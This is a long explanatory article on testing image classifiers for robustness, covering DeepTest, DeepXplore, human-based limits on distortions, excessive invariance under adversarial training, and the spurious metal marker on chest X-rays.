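DeepTest chose combinations of changes by searching for pictures that activated network units that earlier pictures had left inactive. The share of units that a set of pictures activates is its neuron coverage, modelled on the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Starting from 100 pictures, the search raised coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing network from 46% to 88%. Searching this way helps to find varied failures, but a picture can activate new units without resembling anything on a road.

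Further training on artificial fog and rain lowered Epoch's mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. The test used the same kind of artificial fog, so, as in the camera experiments, the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

### Asking several networks

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used disagreement between networks instead of a metamorphic relation. They gave the same picture to three driving networks. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so a tester can find likely errors without knowing the correct steering angle.

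The program starts from a picture on which all the networks agree. It calculates how changes to the pixels would affect each network's output, then alters the picture step by step to make one network disagree with the others. For lighting, the program must make every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. Starting from 2,000 pictures for each network, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements. In one example, a network steered left in the original picture but steered right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

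This method checks whether the networks agree on the angle for the darker picture, whatever the correct angle is, so it doesn't assume that brightness is irrelevant. But the counts come from a search for failures, like Xiao and colleagues' search for the worst background, so they aren't an estimate of how often the networks fail on the road.

The method also misses any mistake all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem because developers mostly build and train networks independently. That independence is doubtful for their three driving networks, which were versions of one Nvidia design trained on the same collection of pictures.

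### The conditions a car must handle

Neither method determines how dark or foggy the test pictures should be. For a car, testers can base that choice on its operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft global technical regulation, says manufacturers must describe the system's operating domain, which covers geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, adds that they must test the system in simulation, on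 tracks and on real roads. Within that domain, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software vendor's summary.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, such a description supplies the domain of the robustness claim. Take an invented shuttle bus that must drive on city streets, by day or under street lights, whenever visibility is at least 100 metres. If visibility V means the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, an object at distance d keeps

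0.05^(d / V)

of its contrast. At a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead keeps 22%, so the test should include fog of that strength. At a visibility of 50 metres the pedestrian keeps only 5%, but the shuttle is not supposed to be driving then. The five severities of ImageNet-C, by contrast, are the same whatever the classifier is for. Fog from a photo filter has no visibility in metres, so a tester can't tell whether it belongs in the shuttle's test.

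The conditions also occur together, so if the description allows rain, darkness and worn lane markings, the test should include a dark, wet street with worn markings unless the manufacturer has excluded that combination.

Outside the domain, the shuttle should detect that the fog has become too thick and do something safe, such as slowing down and stopping, or handing control to a person if one is on board. Regulators call this a fallback, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists fallback requirements among the provisions of a parallel UN regulation. A test in thicker fog should check whether the fallback starts, not whether the steering stays the same. Since no sensor measures visibility exactly, the manufacturer also needs a margin, and the shuttle may sometimes have to stop at a visibility of 110 metres so that it reliably stops at 100.

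The manufacturer chooses the conditions its vehicle is designed to drive in. If it excludes fog, it doesn't have to show that the vehicle steers well in fog, only that it deals safely with fog when it comes. Excluding fog makes the steering test easier to pass, but it also makes the vehicle less useful.

### Changing one feature at a time

Artificial fog changes lane markings, sky, cars and trees all at once, so a failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, present a tool called Detect that changes single features. It relies on an image generator with 9,088 internal settings, many of which control one visible feature, such as a person's eyebrows or the light on a face. To test a classifier that recognises whether someone is wearing glasses, the tool works as follows:

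1. It generates a face and records the classifier's score for the label.
2. It estimates how strongly each setting affects that score, and keeps the most influential settings.
3. It changes one setting at a time in the direction that should lower the score, and keeps the changes that lower it by more than 40%.
4. A vision-language model compares the two pictures, with a third picture marking where they differ, and reports whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several faces determines whether the setting is relevant.
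5. If the setting is irrelevant but still affected the score, the tool records a spurious feature. If it is relevant, the tool looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

The 40% threshold reintroduces a tolerance into label testing. Under the usual conversion, a score of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability of glasses. A 40% fall leaves a score of 3, or 95.3%. The tool records this as a failure, even though the label is the same and the flip rate is zero.

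Chen and colleagues define an irrelevant feature as one that never changes the correct label of any picture. A vote over a few faces is a much weaker check. The instructions to the vision-language model also tell it to ignore "irrelevant changes such as lighting or color tone". So people had already decided that lighting doesn't matter, and the model only applied their decision to individual pictures. For medical images and dog breeds, the researchers don't trust a general model to judge relevance, and they use a simpler version of the tool without this step.

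They compared two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. One was a ResNet-50, and they had trained its whole network further on faces. The other was SWAG, a transformer, and they had trained only its last layers. They chose SWAG because earlier work had reported that it resisted spurious features.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at recognising glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Large falls in score, from settings that mattered for more than one face | 415 | 168 |
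| Of these, from relevant changes | 329 | 55 |
| Of these, from irrelevant changes | 86 (21%) | 113 (67%) |

The irrelevant features for ResNet-50 included clothing, eyebrow height and the style of the frames. For SWAG they included face width, exposure and the strength of the light. The researchers conclude that SWAG relies more on spurious features, which ordinary accuracy had not revealed.

The size of the difference is uncertain. The table leaves out settings that mattered for only one face, which removes 356 of SWAG's 524 large score drops but only 133 of ResNet-50's 548. SWAG's percentage is also high partly because changes to the glasses themselves rarely lowered its score.

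The experiment closest to road cameras used YOLOv8, a network that finds cars in pictures. Its score changed with colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. The researchers treated every feature as irrelevant because their generator produced only cars.

They also fine-tuned the last layer of the ResNet-50 on some of the generated faces. The model's accuracy on other generated faces close to the border between the two labels rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the training and test pictures came from the same generator and vision-language model.

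### When the generated picture is invalid

A generator can produce a picture that no camera would take, or one that no longer matches its label. Even Detect's settings are not perfectly separate, so changing the glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows. A classifier's failure on an impossible face may not matter.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five test generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic checkers and 220 people. The automatic checkers classified 84% of the generated inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as the kind of input the classifier is for. Some valid inputs did not keep their expected label, so the share of usable tests must have been lower.

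Even when 84% of the generated pictures are valid, the share of reported failures that are genuine can be much lower. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures, of which 840 are valid, and a classifier fails on 5% of the valid pictures and half of the invalid ones. It then fails on 42 valid and 80 invalid pictures, so about two thirds of the reported failures come from invalid pictures. This share is highest for good classifiers, because they rarely fail on valid pictures.

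The figure is also several years old and need not apply to newer generators. Chen and colleagues measured how similar their changed pictures were to the originals, but similarity doesn't establish validity, since a small change can produce an impossible face and a large change can produce an ordinary one. Tian and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of only 2%, but they judged their own tool's results and describe the check as subjective and approximate. They also asked whether the steering was safe, not whether the picture could have come from a real camera. Independent observers could check both the picture and its label, and help set the limits of a change before the test begins.

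## How far a change can go before the right answer changes

Almost any change to an image that preserves the right answer will alter it if made strong enough. People still see a cow in a photograph at half its original brightness. But pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so multiplying them all by 0.001 and rounding to the nearest integer turns the photograph into a black rectangle. The same darkening turns a photograph of a camel into an identical rectangle, so a classifier must give both the same label. A classifier that can tell the original photographs apart therefore can't be invariant to darkening this strong.

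An invariance test has to limit the range of changes it covers. If a picture is darkened enough, it no longer supports any answer. Other changes make a different answer correct, as when a few extra pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. To find where the range should end, researchers have measured what people can still recognise and have searched for changes that alter people's answers but not a network's.

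### Measuring what people can still see

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set a requirement for vision software in products such as self-driving cars. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the software's either.

This needs a scale for the strength of a change, and the setting in an editing program won't do. The same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. Hu and colleagues instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives:

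visual change = 1 − VIF.

The result runs from 0 to 1, and they set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

They chose eight distortions with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision, then measured people in three steps:

1. For each distortion, they made 1,000 pairs of an original and a distorted picture, with strengths spread over the whole scale.
2. About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not a car". Five people labelled each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
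3. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. The required range ends there.

They did this once for accuracy and once for consistency, which is how often the answer matched the one given for the original image. The table shows where each range ends. The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested four of the distortions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

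| | Accuracy, ImageNet | Consistency, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | |

People could still pick out cars when, by this measure, blur had removed nearly all the visual information. This is probably because the question was easy, since a blurred outline can be enough to identify a car but not its make. The ranges also depend on the pictures. People failed at much lower levels of frost on the small pictures, so a tester can't apply one collection's limit to another.

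The limits are approximate. For brightness, the paper's table gives the accuracy limit as 0.87, but its text gives 0.80. Hu and colleagues checked that random subsets containing 60% of the pictures produced curves compatible with those from the full data, but the full data include the same pictures.

Still, the measurements show that ImageNet-C's fixed severities don't match the range of changes people tolerate. Its brightness changes go beyond that range, while its noise, defocus blur and frost don't reach its limit.

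### What the models had to do

Hu and colleagues require that, within the human range, a model's accuracy does not fall and its predictions stay as stable as they are under barely visible changes. These requirements limit the accuracy gap and the flip rate described in the first section. None of the 13 image classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

A standard ResNet-50 lost only 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on the ImageNet pictures, depending on the distortion. The losses on CIFAR-10 were larger, from 0.8 to 8 points.

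The statistical rule is also very strict. A model passes only if

(accuracy on originals − accuracy on distorted pictures) + 1.645 × (standard error of this difference) ≤ 0.

A model whose accuracy did not drop would still fail, because the second term is positive. In the paper's example of ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the standard error is 0.61 points, so to pass, the model would have to do about 1 point better on the noisy pictures than on the originals, where its accuracy was already 99.5%. The standard for people is more lenient, because their range ends only where a decline is statistically clear, and a small decline within it counts as none. A tester could make the comparison fairer by allowing the model a small tolerance.

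Among seven CIFAR-10 models under JPEG compression, one ranked second at keeping its accuracy but last at keeping its predictions unchanged, so the separate consistency check revealed instability that accuracy alone did not show.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiment to 7,718 participants, 14 distortions and 16 categories. Instead of fixing an end point, they compare people and models at every strength, from the untouched picture to one with no visual information left:

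closeness to people = 1 − (area by which people's curve lies above the model's) / (area under people's curve).

A model scores 1 if it does at least as well as people at every strength of the change, so it loses no points on pictures that people can't recognize either. None of the models matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, though a few did slightly better than people at some strengths. The models included CLIP and a large DINOv2, both several years old.

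Both studies cover only changes that degrade the pixels, such as noise and blur, so their scale doesn't apply to rotation or a new background. They also use what people recognise at a glance as the standard, and a driver who watches the road for several seconds may recognise more. A product may need a different range from the one people tolerate. For a car, the range needed depends on the conditions its manufacturer has declared.

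### Keeping the answer when the digit changes

Measuring people shows where a model may stop being invariant. It doesn't reveal whether the model stays invariant for too long.

Research on adversarial examples had mostly looked for the opposite fault. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, usually so slightly that people hardly notice. The common defence is adversarial training, which searches within a fixed limit for the change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the changed picture its original label. This assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct label.

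In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed that the assumption can fail. They call a network excessively invariant if it gives the same answer when the correct answer has changed.

They demonstrate this with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Nearly all the pixels are close to one or the other. If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, it will ignore almost any change of less than 0.5 per pixel, which makes it look extremely robust. But someone can add grey strokes of brightness 0.49 to a picture of a 1 so that people see a 4. The rounding removes the strokes, so the rest of the network receives the same picture as before and still answers "1".

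For networks without this step, the researchers wrote a program that looks for a small change that turns one digit into another. Given an 8, it rotates, shifts and resizes the training pictures of other digits until one, perhaps a 3, overlaps the 8 as closely as possible. It then copies onto the 8 only the groups of differing pixels that seem necessary to make a 3. Successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

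A second version of the program could alter every pixel by at most 0.3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) added a limit of 0.4, and one of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

| Change | Made by | Share for which people switched to another digit |
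|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

(The figure of 55% is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues write that at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 pictures, but Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in their text, and only 48 fits the other counts in the two papers.)

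One striking case is a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it away from the correct original label. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. People switched to a different label for 37% of those pictures, and the network agreed with people on only 63%. For the pictures altered by hand, the figures were 88% and 12%. The proof was correct, but the network kept answering "3" when the altered picture showed a 5.

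### Why no fixed pixel distance works

Lowering the limit does not solve the problem, because no limit is right for every change. For example, a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, might show a distant cow on grass. The grass has brightness 0.6, and the cow covers 100 pixels of brightness 0.2. One common measure of the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

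- Painting grass over the cow changes 100 pixels by 0.4, a distance of √(100 × 0.4²) = 4.
- Darkening the whole picture slightly changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05, a distance of √(10,000 × 0.05²) = 5.

The larger change darkens the image a little but leaves the cow in it, while the smaller one removes the cow and leaves only grass. A limit of 5 or more requires the network to still answer "cow" when there is only grass, and a lower limit leaves the harmless darkening out of the test.

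Other simple measures don't solve the problem. The number of changed pixels is 100 for removing the cow and 10,000 for the darkening. The largest change in any pixel is 0.4 both for removing the cow and for brightening the whole picture by 0.4, which leaves the cow just as distinct from the grass.

The same is true of real photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry produces a distance of 23.2 from the original, while an almost invisible change produces a larger distance of 24.3.

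Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that reliably tracks the correct label is as hard as classification itself. Suppose a measure always placed pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels. One could then keep a single example of each category and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. This would always be right, so the measure would already solve the classification problem. VIF is closer to human vision than a pixel distance, but it isn't such a measure, so Hu and colleagues had to ask people where each range ends.

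### A trade-off between two faults

When the limit on a change doesn't match the point where the right answer changes, making a network less sensitive to irrelevant changes can make it miss relevant ones. The next table compares four networks when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. The first column shows accuracy against the original label when a program searches for changes that make the network fail. The second column covers only the pictures that people read as a different digit after the change, and shows how often the network also gave the new digit.

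| | Keeps the original label under attack | Gives the new digit when people do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

ABS and Binary-ABS are designed to resist small changes, and Binary-ABS includes a rounding step like the one above. Apart from the tie at zero, the order of the networks in one column is the reverse of the order in the other. The second column is based on only 21 pictures, so 33% means seven of them. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with rising limits, and their answers matched people's less often as the limit rose. Even a limit of 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

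The ordinary network is not a good alternative, since it missed two thirds of the new digits and had no resistance to attack. Adversarial training fixed the lack of resistance but made the network miss even more of the new digits.

A network can ignore such changes and still classify 99% of normal digits correctly because, according to the researchers, MNIST varies too little. Its digits are centred and upright, and few are ambiguous between one digit and another. Within MNIST, even the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, and small changes to each pixel don't affect that number much, which makes it a very robust shortcut. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

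Digits are a very simple case. Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no one had trained networks to withstand large changes on anything else. There is also some evidence from colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that a leading network had got wrong. It classed 727 of them as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or had added an object with a different label. The share among all attacked pictures may well be lower, since the study examined only pictures the network got wrong. Scoring those 727 against their original labels counts them as errors by the network, but a network that gave the original labels would be excessively invariant.

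### Pictures that a network treats as the same

The digit experiments look for failures close to an existing picture, while *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) looks far from one. Its program starts from a reference picture, such as a photograph of a cup, and searches for a new picture that differs from it as much as possible while keeping the network's output for "cup" close to its original level.

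The program uses an image generator to produce 50 candidates at a time, keeps the best and varies them, for up to 500 rounds. It can measure a candidate's difference from the reference in pixels, or in the network's responses at a middle or late stage of processing. When it used pixels, the images differed mainly in brightness and contrast. When it used the middle stage, they differed mostly in texture and colour, and when it used the late stage, the differences included new viewpoints or several objects instead of one.

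The researchers made such pictures for 12 categories, including goldfish, candle, minibus and cup, using two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Twenty-five people saw 540 pictures, including unaltered photographs, for a twentieth of a second each, and assigned each to one of the 12 categories. If a network still classifies an altered cup as a cup only when people would, people should recognise the pictures made with it.

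Overall, people recognised pictures from the adversarially trained network significantly more often than those from the ordinary one. They did best on the adversarially trained network's pictures when the program had maximised the difference in pixels, and worst when it had used the late stage. The ordinary network showed the opposite trend, with late-stage pictures the easiest to recognise, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank with depth.

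This result is compatible with the digit experiments, where adversarial training made networks *more* likely to disagree with people, because the two tests used changes of different sizes. The digit pictures differ from the originals just enough to show a different digit, and they lie within the distance that the network was trained to ignore. Tausani and colleagues' pictures lie far beyond any such distance. A network can keep its answer too often near its training pictures and still come closer to people in the range of pictures it classifies as cups. Neither result shows that adversarial training makes excessive invariance better or worse in general.

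The late-stage decline may also be specific to one kind of adversarial training. With another kind, which limits the largest change in any pixel, the pictures remained recognisable or became more so with depth, but this was tested on other networks, not people. In the experiment with people, participants had to pick one of 12 categories, so the results can't distinguish pictures that looked like something else from those that were unrecognisable.

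### The classifier that always says "cow"

Jacobsen and colleagues describe the extreme case of excessive invariance, a classifier that gives every input the same label. If that label is "cow", this is the classifier from the first section that is invariant to any set of changes, and its accuracy is perfect when all the test pictures show cows. It would also meet both of Hu and colleagues' requirements, apart from their statistical margin, because neither its accuracy nor its predictions get worse when the pictures change.

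A test suite needs changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that should not. A tester could take 100 photographs of cows in meadows and edit each one twice, once by moving the cow to a beach and once by replacing the cow with a camel. The table gives the share of correct answers for four imaginary classifiers. The classifier that relies on the background has learned to associate grass with cows and sand with camels.

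| | Cow on a beach (should stay "cow") | Camel in the meadow (should become "camel") | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cow" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Goes by the background | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses "cow" or "camel" | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Goes by the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test has to specify the correct label after the second edit, because a classifier that switched to "minibus" would also have changed its label. The two results also should not be averaged together. If a suite has 900 changes that should not affect the label and 100 that should, a classifier that always outputs "cow" scores 90%. Counting a photograph as a pass only if both answers are correct avoids this.

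Replacing a cow with a camel is a large change, and a classifier may detect it but miss a smaller one that matters just as much. The digit experiments suggest using the smallest change that leads most people to choose a different label. When people disagree about a picture, neither label should count as an error, though a tester could use the picture to check whether the classifier declines to answer.

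Darkening a picture never turns a cow into a camel, so the tester has to vary the animal separately. The suite could include cows and camels at full brightness and at the dimmest level at which people can still tell them apart. A classifier that answers "cow" for every dark picture would pass on the dim cows but fail on the dim camels.

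## A metal marker on chest X-rays: who decides what is irrelevant

Technicians often put a small metal marker in the corner of a chest X-ray to show which side of the body is which. The marker has no connection with the health of the lungs, so a program that looks for pneumonia should presumably ignore it. Most people would agree, but they might give different reasons, and those reasons don't always lead to the same test.

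Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made the marker well known in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. To test whether a network trained at one hospital also works at others, they collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| | X-rays | Share with the label "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
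| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept those from Indiana for testing. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

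| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on X-rays from NIH did clearly worse on those from Mount Sinai, and vice versa. They also scored lower on X-rays from Indiana than on those from the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

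The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately. The combined score can be higher because it also includes comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals, and pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and its AUC was 0.861. The published results imply that about 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. The AUC of such a rule is the average of these two shares, or 0.86.

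This doesn't help a doctor, because all the patients she compares are at her own hospital. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the jointly trained network correctly cleared 71% of the other X-rays in the combined set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at NIH and 23% in Indiana.

### What the marker did and did not do

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal marker was among the most influential clues, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

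The marker turned up in the network trained to name hospitals. People often retell this as a network diagnosing pneumonia by looking at the marker, which the study doesn't show. A separate experiment provides the evidence that pneumonia networks use information about the hospital. The researchers put together five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia cases always made up 5% of a collection, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

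| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals. In Indiana the scores fell instead, though with so few cases the confidence intervals overlap and the fall is uncertain.

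A tester could erase the marker from every X-ray and find a flip rate of zero, but the network may still rely on which hospital took the X-ray, because most of the rest of the image also indicates the hospital. The researchers suggest differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images as possible clues. To rule out this reliance, the modifier would have to include everything that varies with the hospital, and nobody has a complete list.

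The problem also arises within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

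### Is the hospital bad evidence?

Using the hospital to diagnose a patient is not obviously wrong, since it could help in the same way that location helps to identify a toad. Suppose a shadow on the lung is three times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. Taking the labels at face value, the odds that a patient with a shadow has pneumonia are 34.2/65.8 × 3 = 1.56 at Mount Sinai, a probability of about 61%, and 1.2/98.8 × 3 = 0.036 at NIH, or about 4%. A doctor who ignored the difference between the hospitals would be discarding information.

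But the labels need careful interpretation. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Most of its X-rays also came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospital therefore predicts both how reports are written and labelled and how ill the patients are. How ill they are would be useful information if the classifier were meant to estimate risk rather than judge what the lungs show.

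Even the marker is relevant to some questions. If the program had to say *which* lung is infected, it would need to distinguish left from right. Someone may have stored the picture the wrong way round, and the marker is there so that people can check.

Bell and Wang (2026) use the case in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* to ask what exactly is wrong with a model that relies on the marker. (They describe it as something the pneumonia model had learned to detect, but their question doesn't depend on this.) They give four possible answers:

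- The marker is irrelevant to the task.
- The link between marker and disease will not generalise to other hospitals.
- A doctor would not use it.
- Relying on it could harm patients.

### What 287 papers say

To find out which of these reasons researchers give, Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers that mention "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut". They read 65 papers closely to draw up their categories, then applied the categories to the rest of the search results. After removing irrelevant and low-quality papers, they had 287 left.

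| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper could fall under several headings, so the counts add up to 375. Hardly any of these papers used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The survey covers research on text as well as images, and it misses papers that describe the same problem in other words. It shows what researchers published, which may differ from how they reached their decisions. Bell and Wang acknowledge this but argue that publications still show what a field considers worth justifying.

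They are most critical of the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, which is that it fails to generalise. Authors who demand that a model generalise rarely say to which conditions. It can't be all of them, because for any correlation one can imagine data in which it is absent or reversed, so every correlation would count as spurious. Some authors ask for "natural" shifts, but this could mean pictures from another city or another continent, and a correlation may hold in one and not the other. For the pneumonia program, "other hospitals" could mean a clinic across town with the same scanners, or a children's hospital abroad.

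What counts as relevant depends on exactly how the task is described, and in image classification that description often comes from the list of labels. Bell and Wang show an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a fish. The correct label is "tench" and the list has no entry for "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant. Someone who wanted to know what is happening in the picture would also need to know about the angler.

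We can require a model to use the same features as people only if we know which features people use. Findings about visual perception differ between societies, and most participants in psychological research come from Western, educated and fairly rich ones. People are also not always the right standard. In medicine, the aim is often to do better than they do, as Geirhos and colleagues noted in discussing intended solutions.

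Someone has to decide what counts as harm and for whom. In a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so hair-colour classifiers tend to use gender. Researchers call this spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that this particular correlation does much harm.

### Where the four reasons part

All four reasons count against the marker, so it is a persuasive example but a poor one for telling the reasons apart. Each feature in the table is objectionable entirely or mainly for one reason. The first comes from Zech and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

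| What the program relies on | Relevant to the lungs? | Works at other hospitals? | Would a doctor use it? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A portable scanner took the X-ray | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the use |
| A shadow that appears only with one make of scanner | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with that scanner |
| A faint pattern in infected lungs that no doctor can see | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
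| A sign of infection that body fat hides | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who can't leave their beds, and these patients have pneumonia more often. A doctor who hears that someone is bedridden will rightly be more worried, although the type of scanner isn't itself evidence about the lungs. If the program only sets the order in which a radiologist reads the X-rays, moving bedridden patients up may do little harm. If it decides which X-rays a radiologist reads at all, it may miss pneumonia in people who walked in.

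In the last row, the program finds fewer cases among heavier patients at every hospital. The objection is that most of the errors affect one group of patients, even if the program's average accuracy is excellent and radiologists have the same difficulty.

A feature can also generalise and still be bad for other reasons. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube because treatment has already begun, so a network may learn to look for tubes. It could do well wherever doctors treat the condition this way, and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. The network then fails to generalise to new arrivals, but a tester would discover this only after deciding to include them in the test.

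### Patterns that no doctor can see

Philosophers have discussed the faint pattern in the third row more than the other cases. Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) starts from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong answers that another network had given. The trained network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really help to predict the labels, although people don't recognise them.

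One response is to trust only the features that people find natural. Buckner connects this with an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Both descriptions fit the observations, so the observations alone don't justify expecting the next emerald to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that has worked well so far. Buckner points out that this doesn't rule out other features working too. There is also little reason to think that evolution prepared people to read X-rays.

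A pattern that predicts the label could be an artefact, created by the equipment or the processing, rather than a feature of the thing in the picture. Buckner's examples include lens flare, the streaks and circles that a bright lamp produces in a camera. They help to locate the lamp, but they aren't part of the scene. Another example is his own migraine. While he was living in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a jagged disturbance in his vision, and this happened nowhere else during his stay. The disturbance perfectly predicted that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest. By contrast, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that people can't.

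A program's success at new hospitals doesn't always show which of the two possibilities is true. If every hospital used the same make of scanner for its sickest patients, a trace left by that scanner would predict pneumonia at all of them.

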